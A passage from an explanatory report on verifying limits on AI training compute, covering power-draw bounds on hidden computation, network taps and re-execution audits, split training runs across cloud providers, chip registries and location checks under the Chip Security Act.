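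Training that the rules allow could also set off an alarm. A site permitted to fine-tune models will often show a training rhythm in its power use, and the tracker doesn't measure the size of the run.

### Why can't the verifier count operations from power?

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computation a power reading could fail to rule out. They start from the relation

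P = r × F + P₀,

where P is the power in watts, r is the energy that each operation uses, F is the number of operations per second, and P₀ is overhead such as cooling and the power an idle chip draws.

The verifier measures P but doesn't know r, F or P₀. Suppose the overhead is 80 watts and the meter reads 300. The chip could be doing 100 trillion operations a second at 2.2 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), or 200 trillion at 1.1 picojoules each. Either would account for the remaining 220 watts.

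The energy a chip uses per operation varies widely. When Kimpson and colleagues multiplied large matrices in 60 different ways on an A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules. The number format made the biggest difference, a factor of 13.5 between 32-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The values being multiplied made a difference of almost a factor of two, because a circuit uses more energy when more of its bits change. Where the chip stored the data hardly mattered for this kind of work.

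The researchers estimate from other work that the chip's voltage could also change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5, but they couldn't control the voltage on the machine they used.

### The energy limit and the capacity limit

Suppose an operator declares some work and secretly does more on the same chip. The calculation assumes that the verifier has a perfect meter and that some other method, such as re-execution, has confirmed that the declared work really ran. Over a period of length T, the total energy is

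E = r_dec × C_dec + r_hid × C_hid + E₀.

Here C_dec and C_hid are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_dec and r_hid are the average energy used per declared and hidden operation, and E₀ is the overhead energy.

The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could explain. If a declared operation can cost anything from r_low to r_high, the verifier must allow for r_high, and for the highest plausible overhead as well. An operator whose declared work really costs r_low, with the overhead at its lowest, can spend the difference on hidden work:

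C_hid ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C_dec + ΔE₀] ÷ r_hid,

where ΔE₀ is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead energy. In this limit, r_hid takes the lowest value the hardware allows, since cheaper operations let the operator hide more of them.

It is easier to compare machines if we divide by C_max, the most operations the chip could do in the period using the declared number format. C_max is the chip's peak rate in that format, F_max, multiplied by T. Let h be the share of this capacity that the declared work uses (C_dec ÷ C_max), and let ΔP₀ be the gap in overhead power (ΔE₀ ÷ T). Then

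energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hid + ΔP₀ ÷ (r_hid × F_max).

Hidden work must also fit in the time that the declared work leaves free, which is at most 1 − h of the period. If the chip runs the hidden format γ times as fast as the declared one, then

capacity limit = γ × (1 − h).

The largest share of C_max that the operator could hide is the smaller of the two limits. Kimpson and colleagues call this share β.

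They illustrate the capacity limit with a half-used chip. Suppose the chip could do 12 operations in the period using the declared 16-bit format. The declared work takes six of these, or half the period. The hidden work uses an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast, so 12 hidden operations fit in the other half. The total of 18 exceeds the 12 that the chip could have done in 16-bit arithmetic alone.

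Declaring more work has opposite effects on the two limits. It increases the uncertainty in energy use that could mask hidden work, but leaves less machine time for that work. If verified work really filled the machine's whole capacity, the operator couldn't hide any other work.

### How large is the limit on an A100?

The researchers measured each quantity on A100 chips, using 16-bit declared work and 8-bit hidden work.

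| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r_low, r_high | Lowest and highest energy per declared operation | 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules |
| r_hid | Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| ΔP₀ | Gap between highest and lowest overhead | 41.2 watts |
| F_max | Peak rate in the declared format | 312 trillion operations a second |
| γ | Speed of the hidden format compared with the declared one | 2 |

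With these values, the energy limit is about 2.14h + 0.26 and the capacity limit is 2 − 2h. They are equal when h is about 0.42, where β is 1.16. So in the worst case, the verifier can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the machine could have done in the declared format.

An h of 0.42 isn't unusual, since Meta's Llama 3 training ran at about 40% of the chips' peak speed. But the formula assumes that declared work runs at peak speed and then leaves the chip free. A real chip spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips, and hidden work could fill only part of that time. When Kimpson and colleagues replaced the published peak speeds with the speeds their own programs reached, the worst case fell to 0.91.

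The formula also assumes that the operator can run both declared and hidden work in their least energy-intensive forms, with the lowest overhead, all at once, which may be impossible. To measure how much work an operator could actually hide, the researchers ran matched pairs of jobs on another A100. One job did only the declared work, in an energy-intensive form. The other did the same number of declared operations in a less energy-intensive form and used the saved energy for hidden work. The verifier accepted the second job if its total energy was no more than three standard deviations above the honest average.

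The largest hidden job that passed amounted to 0.41 of the machine's capacity, at a utilisation for which the formula allows up to 0.72. So the worst case for this chip and this kind of verifier is between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is too high for a meter to serve as a count of operations.

### What would tighten the limit?

The researchers then worked out how far β would fall if the verifier had more information. Each row of the table also assumes the conditions in the rows above it.

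| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| Its energy cost, from running it again under the same operating conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two tested parts of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

Re-execution helps because it measures how much energy the declared work should have used. But it works only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, which is linked to its voltage. Otherwise β stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say no method of establishing the clock speed is ready for use, though an antenna beside the rack might pick it up. They also assumed that the energy used per operation would differ by no more than 0.05 picojoules between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Four A100s of the same model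 differed by only 2–3%, but with a gap of 0.2 picojoules, which might be realistic between different makes of chip, β would be 0.54.

The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that the evader's hidden operations do useful work. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiments only multiplied zeros, which accomplishes nothing. An operation in a real language-model layer used about five times as much energy, so the same spare energy would power a fifth as many. This is a reasonable objection to the figure of 1.16, but the researchers tested only two versions of one layer from one model, and they don't claim that all useful work takes at least this much energy. The figure of 0.059 therefore describes a case favourable to the verifier, who can't reach it just by buying better instruments.

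Knowing the hidden format also helps. If the hidden work is 16-bit, γ falls to 1 and each operation uses more energy, which reduces the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66, or to 0.23 with re-execution. Kimpson and colleagues think this is a fair assumption for hidden training, because 8-bit integers aren't suitable for training a frontier model from scratch. But the assumption may not hold on newer chips, where developers can use faster formats. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* describes training in a 4-bit format, for example.

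These figures are for single chips, and the researchers read the energy from the chips' own counters. A building's meter also measures the power used for cooling, networking and power conversion. According to Ardestani and colleagues, GPUs typically account for a little over 70% of a rack's power, and the site's cooling sometimes needs more than its planned share in summer. Overhead would therefore probably be more uncertain for a building. Kimpson and colleagues leave the calculation for a whole facility as an open problem.

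Even with the most favourable figure, a large run could go unnoticed. Thirty thousand H100s at their 16-bit peak could do about 2.6 × 10^24 operations a day. If 5.9% of that went unnoticed, the hidden total would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 in under a week, 10^25 in 66 days and 10^26 in about 22 months. Nobody has shown, however, that the A100 figure of 5.9% applies to such a site.

### How the two findings fit together

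The same kind of meter can reveal a training run but can't show how much computing took place. The tracker detects a run from a regular pattern in the readings, which doesn't require a figure for the energy used per operation. The bound on computing uses only the total energy, which can't be converted into a number of operations without that figure.

The two methods together would constrain an evader more than either would alone. An operator with enough spare energy for a hidden training run would still have to conceal the run's rhythm, which could use up some of the computing power it had hidden. Kimpson and colleagues also expect that a verifier could learn more about the amount of computation by studying how power changes over time, because real chips can't change their clock speed or power draw arbitrarily.

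But the methods could miss a training run that uses only a small part of a site. In most of the simulations, the main run accounted for 90% of peak power. The tracker still flagged every record when that share was cut to as little as 20%, but the freed power went to the other training and fine-tuning jobs, whose own rhythms may have triggered it. In a separate test, the classifiers caught every run that made up half the load alongside unrelated work. Neither test shows that a meter could detect a run on a tenth of the chips while the rest served customers, and the energy bound often wouldn't rule one out.

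Comparing meters might help detect a run spread over several sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that when several data centres work on one job, their power draws follow the same rhythm. Grid operators already collect readings from substations, but these would have to be frequent enough to capture that rhythm.

A meter can also support simpler checks than counting operations. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for undeclared chips by comparing a site's power draw with what its declared chips should use. An extra 3,000 H100s at full power would add 2.1 megawatts to a site that should draw 21, which would be hard to miss if the declared chips were also running at full power. An extra 300 would add only 1%, which a change in cooling could easily hide.

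Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that there is no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation from analogue measurements. One alternative they suggest is to count the hours that chips are active and subtract those in which the readings match work the verifier has checked. The operator would then have to explain any remaining hours.

The length of a training rhythm can also limit how large a run could have been. If 30,000 H100s showed a training rhythm for only three days, the run couldn't have used more than about 8 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, which is below the European threshold. A rhythm that lasted three months could come from a single run above 10^26 operations or from a series of small, permitted runs. The verifier would need records of the work itself to tell which.

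## Can network records and re-running the work expose what sensors miss?

A verifier with records of the work can require the operator to account for all the computing on a site, then check that account as an auditor checks a company's books. It doesn't have to use power draw to infer what the chips were doing.

1. The operator declares each job, including the model, data, code and chips it used.
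2. Network taps on the cables between machines record the traffic or calculate hashes of it, the same kind of short fingerprint that Shavit would take of a chip's memory.
3. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the full records. This commits the operator, who can't change a record without changing its hash.
4. The verifier chooses some records at random. The operator gives them to a trusted facility, which checks them against the hashes, runs that part of the job again and compares the results.
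5. The verifier adds up the chip time that the declared work needed, and investigates any time left unexplained.

An operator that trains a model but declares that its chips were being used to answer customers would need to show answers that the facility can reproduce. Generating those answers would use chip time the operator wanted for training. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might find a way to construct a record that passes the check with less computation. They suggest extra tests to prevent this, but say it is unclear which would be sufficient.

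### How many samples are enough?

Suppose that 1% of the declared segments of work are false, and that the facility recognises a false segment whenever it re-runs one. The chance that 300 random checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 95%.

Shavit's random inspections rely on the same formula. The chance of catching a false segment depends on the share of segments that are false, so 300 checks work as well for a billion segments as for a million if that share is the same.

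But 1% of a large data centre's work is a lot of computing. At the speed assumed earlier, 30,000 H100s perform about 3.8 × 10^26 operations in a year. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculates the smallest false share that different numbers of checks can rule out. The last column below converts those shares into operations at a site of that size, assuming every segment takes the same amount of computing.

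| Random checks, all passed | False share ruled out with 95% confidence | Operations in that share over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 2.95% | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 300 | Above 0.99% | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 | Above 0.30% | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.10% | 3.8 × 10^23 |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | 1.1 × 10^23 |

Three hundred successful checks would be good evidence that false declarations had not hidden a run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 1,130 checks. The verifier would need to spread the checks over the year, because a check in December is too late to stop a run that finished in March.

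A facility with few chips could re-run the samples. One training step of the largest Llama 3 model took 16,384 H100s about six seconds, or 27 chip-hours. Re-running 300 such steps would take about 8,200 chip-hours, which would cost about $16,000 at $2 per chip-hour and take a facility with 100 chips three and a half days. This assumes that the operator saved the model before every step. If the operator saved it only every 100 steps, the facility would have to start from the last version saved before each sampled step and do about 50 times as much work on average.

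### Why doesn't re-running give exactly the same numbers?

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds the first 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

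An honest operator could fail a check that requires re-run work to match the original exactly. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can slightly change the result because of rounding. That order depends on the type of chip, the software, how engineers have split the model among chips, and how many requests the chip is handling at once. In a language model, one tiny difference can change which token the model outputs, and the rest of the answer is then based on different text.

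The facility could accept results that are close enough, but a dishonest operator could then use the accepted range to hide information in its outputs. Cankaya would instead have the operator log enough detail for the facility to repeat the arithmetic exactly. The log would cover the type of chip, the model's exact parameters, the way the work was split, the software versions, and the number of requests in each forward pass. Only the number of requests changes while a model is serving customers, so the extra logging is small.

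Cankaya reports reproducing the rounding of one small open model, Qwen3 4B, in software that imitates the original order of additions. A facility with such software wouldn't need the same chips as the operator. But the software is a proof of concept that Cankaya hasn't optimised for speed, and it's unclear how much slowdown a verifier could tolerate. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that imitating a whole AI chip in software would cost around 10,000 times as much as the original work. At that rate, re-running one Llama 3 training step would cost more than $500,000. Imitating only the order of additions should be cheaper.

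### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a network tap for all the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Its Secure Gateway Device would handle each packet of data as follows.

1. It overwrites the parts of the packet's address label that a sender can normally fill in freely, since these could carry a secret message. The replacement values are random numbers to which both parties contribute, so neither can choose them.
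2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents of a group of packets and sends only the hash to the verifier.

A glass splitter on the verifier's cable gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own records and can confirm that nothing else left the building. The verifier can check the operator's equipment in a similar way, so neither party has to trust a processor the other supplied.

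Nobody has built the complete device, but many of its parts exist. Researchers have built equipment that cleans packets at 100 gigabits a second, and the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to tap and time-stamp its traffic. Cankaya and colleagues report only a simulation in Python, which ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a 100-gigabit cable. They expect a working demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller sum for parts.

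Storage should be affordable too. The paper assumes a site with 100,000 GPUs that sends out 200 million tokens a second, each in a packet of about 200 bytes. A year of that traffic would fill 1,260 million gigabytes. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, which the paper estimates is less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The real volume should be much smaller, because these figures assume the most wasteful way of sending tokens.

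A device at the boundary is meant to stop a secretly trained model from getting out, and doesn't detect the training run itself. It would be little help against a developer who used the model inside the same data centre and sent out only short results, a danger that Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. They leave the problem of information hidden in incoming traffic to future work.

The largest leak Cankaya and colleagues identify comes from the rounding problem. If the facility accepts small differences when it re-runs inference, they estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would total 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The estimate assumes that the operator controls every answer, which would not be true if most answers went to real customers. Exact re-running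 would remove most of this leak. They note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published software that gives identical results regardless of how many requests a chip handles together, reportedly with little loss of speed.

### A complete system for rival states

Cankaya's working draft puts such taps into a wider system, designed for two states that expect each other to cheat and to spy.

A customer's question enters a group of chips and the answer leaves on the same cable, where a tap hashes all the traffic. The operator keeps the original traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which job. Months later, the verifier can pick some of the hashes. An audit facility inside the data centre then rebuilds the question and answer from the operator's records, runs the model again, and checks whether the job was allowed. Because the hashes remain, the verifier can recheck old work with better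 software, and anyone cheating would have to anticipate what that software could find.

The audit facility would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All would receive identical inputs, and the facility would release a verdict only if they all agreed. Each cluster could still use fast commercial AI chips that nobody trusts. A simple, trusted device would give such a chip the inputs but withhold the operator's declared answer. The device would then compare the chip's answer with the declared one itself, so a compromised chip couldn't just return the expected answer.

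If the operator can't produce a record that matches its hash, it fails the check. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the cause might be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's experience with Llama 3 that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 hardware failures a day. The two states would need to agree on how to tell faults from cheating, and Cankaya's draft doesn't provide a method.

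Most of this system exists only as a design. Apart from the rounding software, the most relevant test is an early experiment by Amodo Design in wiping a machine's memory and checking that nothing remains. Nobody has built the audit facility. To account for unused capacity, the verifier would simulate the hardware and compare the result with what the chips produced, but this step is only a sketch, and Cankaya gives no error rate for it.

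### Can the operator keep its secrets?

The operator's records would contain model parameters, code and customers' conversations. Under both designs, the plain data stays with the operator, and the outside verifier receives hashes and short verdicts.

Even a hash can reveal the data it covers. If it covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens in each package, or hashing about 100 packets together.

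The audit facility is a more serious risk because the verifier's computers would handle the operator's secrets there. Cankaya would isolate those computers from outside networks, make the incoming cables one-way, and let the operator inspect and re-time all outgoing data. A computer set up to leak secrets could still reveal one bit each time it caused a fault, so the parties would agree on a limit for faults. Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could be serious here.

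Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data behind it, might eventually replace the facility. In the work Cankaya cites, one A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. That is slow, but a site could prove only a sample of its work. A site with 200,000 GPUs could set aside 100 of them, produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and rule out a false share above 0.028% with 95% confidence. Cankaya extrapolates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many GPUs for the same number of proofs. However, current proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't reproduce a chip's rounding, and the example covers only inference.

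### What would defeat the accounting?

Random checks can find false records but not work that was never recorded. For inference, Cankaya would tap the traffic entering and leaving each group of a few hundred chips, so that the heavy traffic within the group doesn't have to pass through the tap. But 300 H100s could train a model using 10^24 FLOP in 96 days without sending any gradients outside the group. Monitoring training would require either a boundary around the whole training cluster or taps on the fast links between chips.

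The links between servers and between chips carry too much data to record in full. According to Baker and colleagues, traffic between servers would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, and traffic between individual chips is faster still. Network taps would have to keep random samples instead. The verifier would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic and a way to check whether the samples match the declared program. Baker and colleagues call that check an unsolved problem.

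To find a training run that stays inside a group, the verifier must therefore rely on the accounting for unused capacity. That accounting is the least developed part of the method, and even a 5% error at a site with 30,000 H100s could hide a run above the European threshold. It might help to wipe each group regularly by filling its memory and disks with random data, much as in Monfared and colleagues' memory test. This would erase a half-trained model unless the operator had already copied it out of the group. Cankaya expects a wipe to take tens of minutes for memory and hours for disks. A five-hour wipe every week would take up 3% of the operator's chip time.

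Sampling also fails if the operator can predict which segments will be checked, since it could then run those honestly and falsify the rest. Adding more predictable checks would not reveal this. The operator must therefore commit to all its records before the verifier chooses segments, and the choice must be random and kept secret until the operator has committed.

Some operators will refuse to share their code even with an isolated facility, particularly code for military use, and the facility can't re-run their work without it. If a treaty exempted a tenth of a site with 30,000 H100s for classified work, the exempt chips could perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations in a year, nearly four times the European threshold. A treaty without such exemptions would close this gap, but would probably be harder to negotiate.

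### Do six layers of verification fail independently?

Baker and colleagues would not rely on taps alone. They describe their six layers as largely independent, so one can catch what another misses.

Redundancy of this kind is valuable only if the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers misses 20% of violations. If the misses are independent, all three layers miss the same violation only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each layer's misses come from one shared weakness, all three fail together about 10% of the time, and adding more layers with the same weakness would hardly help. (The numbers are invented.)

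| Layer | What it would check | What could defeat it along with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of each chip's code, models and data | A dishonest chip supplier |
| Network taps | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | A flaw in the trusted facility or in the site's security |
| Sensors such as power meters, with re-running | Whether samples are genuine and total chip use adds up | A flaw in the trusted facility or in the site's security |
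| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Whether staff give consistent accounts | A small, loyal team |
| National intelligence | Leaks, informants and intercepted messages | A small team with good security |

The last column suggests that the layers are less independent than their number implies. Taps and sensors collect different evidence, but both layers need a trusted facility to analyse it. If that facility re-runs work on the same type of chip the operator uses, a manufacturer's backdoor could corrupt both its results and the chips' own signed records. Baker and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest converting the code to run on other hardware. They also accept that chips designed to refuse forbidden work don't fully solve the problem of hidden data centres, because someone would first have to find the older chips without that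 feature, probably with help from informants or satellite images.

The layers also differ in cost and readiness. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so states could start them first. Taps and sensors can be added to existing chips, but accurate monitoring might require making and installing millions of them, one for every chip. Relying on the chips' own security might mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Cankaya's target is for added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%, and to be installed in weeks or months. For 30,000 H100s at the same price, that would be under $90 million, and ideally under $9 million. Nobody has yet built enough of the system to know whether these goals are realistic.

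Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence can make the technical layers harder to evade. A state that wanted to plant a flaw in a chip, tamper with taps or falsify records would need engineers to do it, and any of them might talk. Large AI projects have had many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. But Baker and colleagues expect AI systems to take over more of this engineering work. As teams shrink, all three human sources would become less effective at the same time, and the technical layers would become easier to evade.

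## What if training is split up, moved to unmonitored chips or made mostly of inference?

A verifier can miss a training run even if it perfectly reads every chip it monitors. The developer may have spread the run over several cloud providers, so that none sees a reportable total, or used chips that no verifier knows about, or most of the run's computing may be inference, which many proposed rules allow.

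### Splitting a run among cloud providers

Banks must report large cash transactions, so some criminals break a large sum into smaller deposits, which is called structuring. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe the same problem in AI. A developer could train a model in stages at different providers, each continuing from the previous one's partly trained model. It could also train at several providers at once and combine the results from time to time. If ten providers each hosted a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run, each would see 10^25 FLOP, well below California's threshold.

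Their solution builds on Heim and colleagues' plan for cloud providers. It assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, and that they all check their customers' identities and report large jobs to one regulator or to each other.

1. For each job, the provider estimates the total number of operations, the number per second, and how fast data passes between servers.
2. It compares these figures with three thresholds. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the first threshold at 10^24, low enough to catch the pieces of a larger run.
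3. The provider or regulator adds up a customer's suspect jobs that ran one after another. It also adds up those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
4. Inspectors visit the customer if the combined total passes the legal limit, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within about three years.

The speed test catches a developer before its total operations reach the limit. Performing 10^26 operations in three years requires about 10^18 operations per second, or some 2,600 H100s at the speed assumed earlier. A developer with fewer chips would need more than three years, and Seferis and Fist count that as success because newer models would have surpassed the developer's model by then. But they also cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations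 today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, so the regulator would have to keep lowering its thresholds.

Seferis and Fist reason from these assumptions and ran no experiments. Their main argument is that a disguise can only add activity. A developer can surround a training job with fake internet traffic, but can't remove the operations that training requires. This is a good reason to think a provider could spot large jobs, but it doesn't help the provider tell which of them are training, because a large chatbot service would also pass the threshold for total operations.

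Inspectors would visit a company running such a service. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because so few customers are this large, but the inspectors would still have to find out what the chips had been running. The method therefore relies on workload classification, which Seferis and Fist call an important prerequisite. They acknowledge that the public datasets for it don't represent frontier training. A provider would probably have to use detectors like those in the earlier sections, which work much better against ordinary training than against training disguised in a new way.

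The method also adds up jobs by customer, so a developer who rented chips through several shell companies would appear as several small customers. Providers would have to trace who owns each company, and chip smugglers already use shell companies to defeat this kind of check.

### Training over slow links

A developer who trains at several sites at once has to move a lot of data between them. Suppose each site must send a full set of gradients at every step. For a model the size of the largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, that is 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. With a step every six seconds, each site would send 135 gigabytes a second, enough to fill about eleven 100-gigabit cables. A cloud provider could easily notice that much traffic.

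Researchers have found ways to exchange updates much less often. Seferis and Fist describe experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which four servers, each with eight H100s, trained models of up to a billion parameters. The servers exchanged about 500 times less data than usual, and the models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. If the same saving held for the larger model, each site would send about 0.27 gigabytes a second, a small fraction of what one cable can carry.

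Seferis and Fist doubted that the method would work at the frontier, because the experiments were about a thousand times too small. Developers have since used it on larger models. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the usual rule, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. This is less than a thousandth of California's threshold, but a run of that size would need inspectors' approval under the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

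Less frequent exchanges may still be visible. At 0.27 gigabytes a second, each site would send over two million gigabytes during a 96-day run. Seferis and Fist point out that a training job normally exchanges nothing with the outside world, so any regular traffic would be suspicious. This argument is convincing when the provider already knows the job is training, but less so when the customer has an ordinary reason to move large files, as a video company does.

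Seferis and Fist concede that providers could not use traffic to connect the jobs in a split training run if the sites hardly communicated. For models made up of many experts, researchers have trained the experts separately and joined them with a short final stage of training. When Seferis and Fist wrote, nobody had shown that this works for a frontier model. If it does, Seferis and Fist think regulators might need chips that can attest to their own work.

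Slow links also undermine rules that exempt small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so a verifier facing a determined state may have to monitor even fairly small ones. The draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100s undeclared, and each server in the early experiments had only eight. At the speed assumed earlier, 38 such servers could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three months if the slow links did not reduce that speed. The treaty would therefore have to stop owners from pooling chips over the internet as well as by cable.

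### Keeping track of the chips

A registry records each chip's serial number, owner and location, and the owner must report any sale, move or loss. The registry works best when it begins at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten describe tracking each new chip through testing and packaging until someone installs it in a monitored facility.

They think this is feasible because so few companies can make the parts. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If governments monitored all of these companies, new chips could not easily disappear, and governments could focus their search for hidden chips on those already sold.

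Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million AI chips. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. If those chips were as fast as H100s, one per cent of them would be enough for the 96-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in, either. Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites and used only public sources. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as compute thresholds fall, finding hidden chips will become impractical before monitoring known chips does.

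Smuggling adds to the number of hidden chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. If those chips were comparable to H100s, they would fill 15 clusters of 30,000. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. But in December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed computers containing NVIDIA's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

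### Proving where a chip is

A chip can remotely give evidence of its location because no signal travels faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual design.

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The message should contain a nonce, as in the signed readings discussed earlier.
2. The chip signs the message with its private key and sends it back.
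3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. The server calculates the farthest the chip could be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Suppose the reply takes 10 milliseconds. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, and light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so a chip connected by fibre is within about 1,000 kilometres. The chip is probably closer than that, because it needs time to sign the message and cables rarely run straight. A cautious verifier would use the 1,500-kilometre limit, because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

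A server in Kuala Lumpur that received this reply could rule out that the chip was in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Hanoi is harder to check, because the city is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. The server would have to be very close to the chip and receive the reply in under a millisecond.

An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so it can only make the chip appear farther away than it is. A slow reply is weak evidence of smuggling, since network congestion also slows replies. A computer planted beside the server couldn't reply in the chip's place without the chip's private key.

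This kind of check is cheap compared with most of the monitoring in earlier sections. Researchers have demonstrated it on H100s. Transformer reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The institute's researchers thought the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Satellite navigation could not replace this check, because its signals are too weak to reach inside a data centre and are easy to fake.

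### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced American chips. In early December 2026 it was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

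The act would not necessarily require the signed replies described above. Infobae, relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, lists site inspections, sworn statements by companies, and signals from the chip as ways to comply. These offer very different levels of assurance, since a smuggler would presumably sign a false statement. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that signals from the chip were the cheapest option.

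The Commerce Department would choose among them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version of the bill that gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement and mentions "periodic" audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who can predict an audit can prepare for it. The objection is sound, and it is why Shavit's inspectors would choose chips at random.

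Chip companies have disputed whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unfeasible. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed his account.

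On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require some tracking itself. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

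The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership*, NVIDIA had not said how it would enforce the requirement or punish a provider that ignored it. Smuggled chips are the least likely to be covered, because a company that diverts chips has no reason to install the tool. The tool could help if an auditor noticed that chips that should be reporting had stopped. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

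### Location does not prove use

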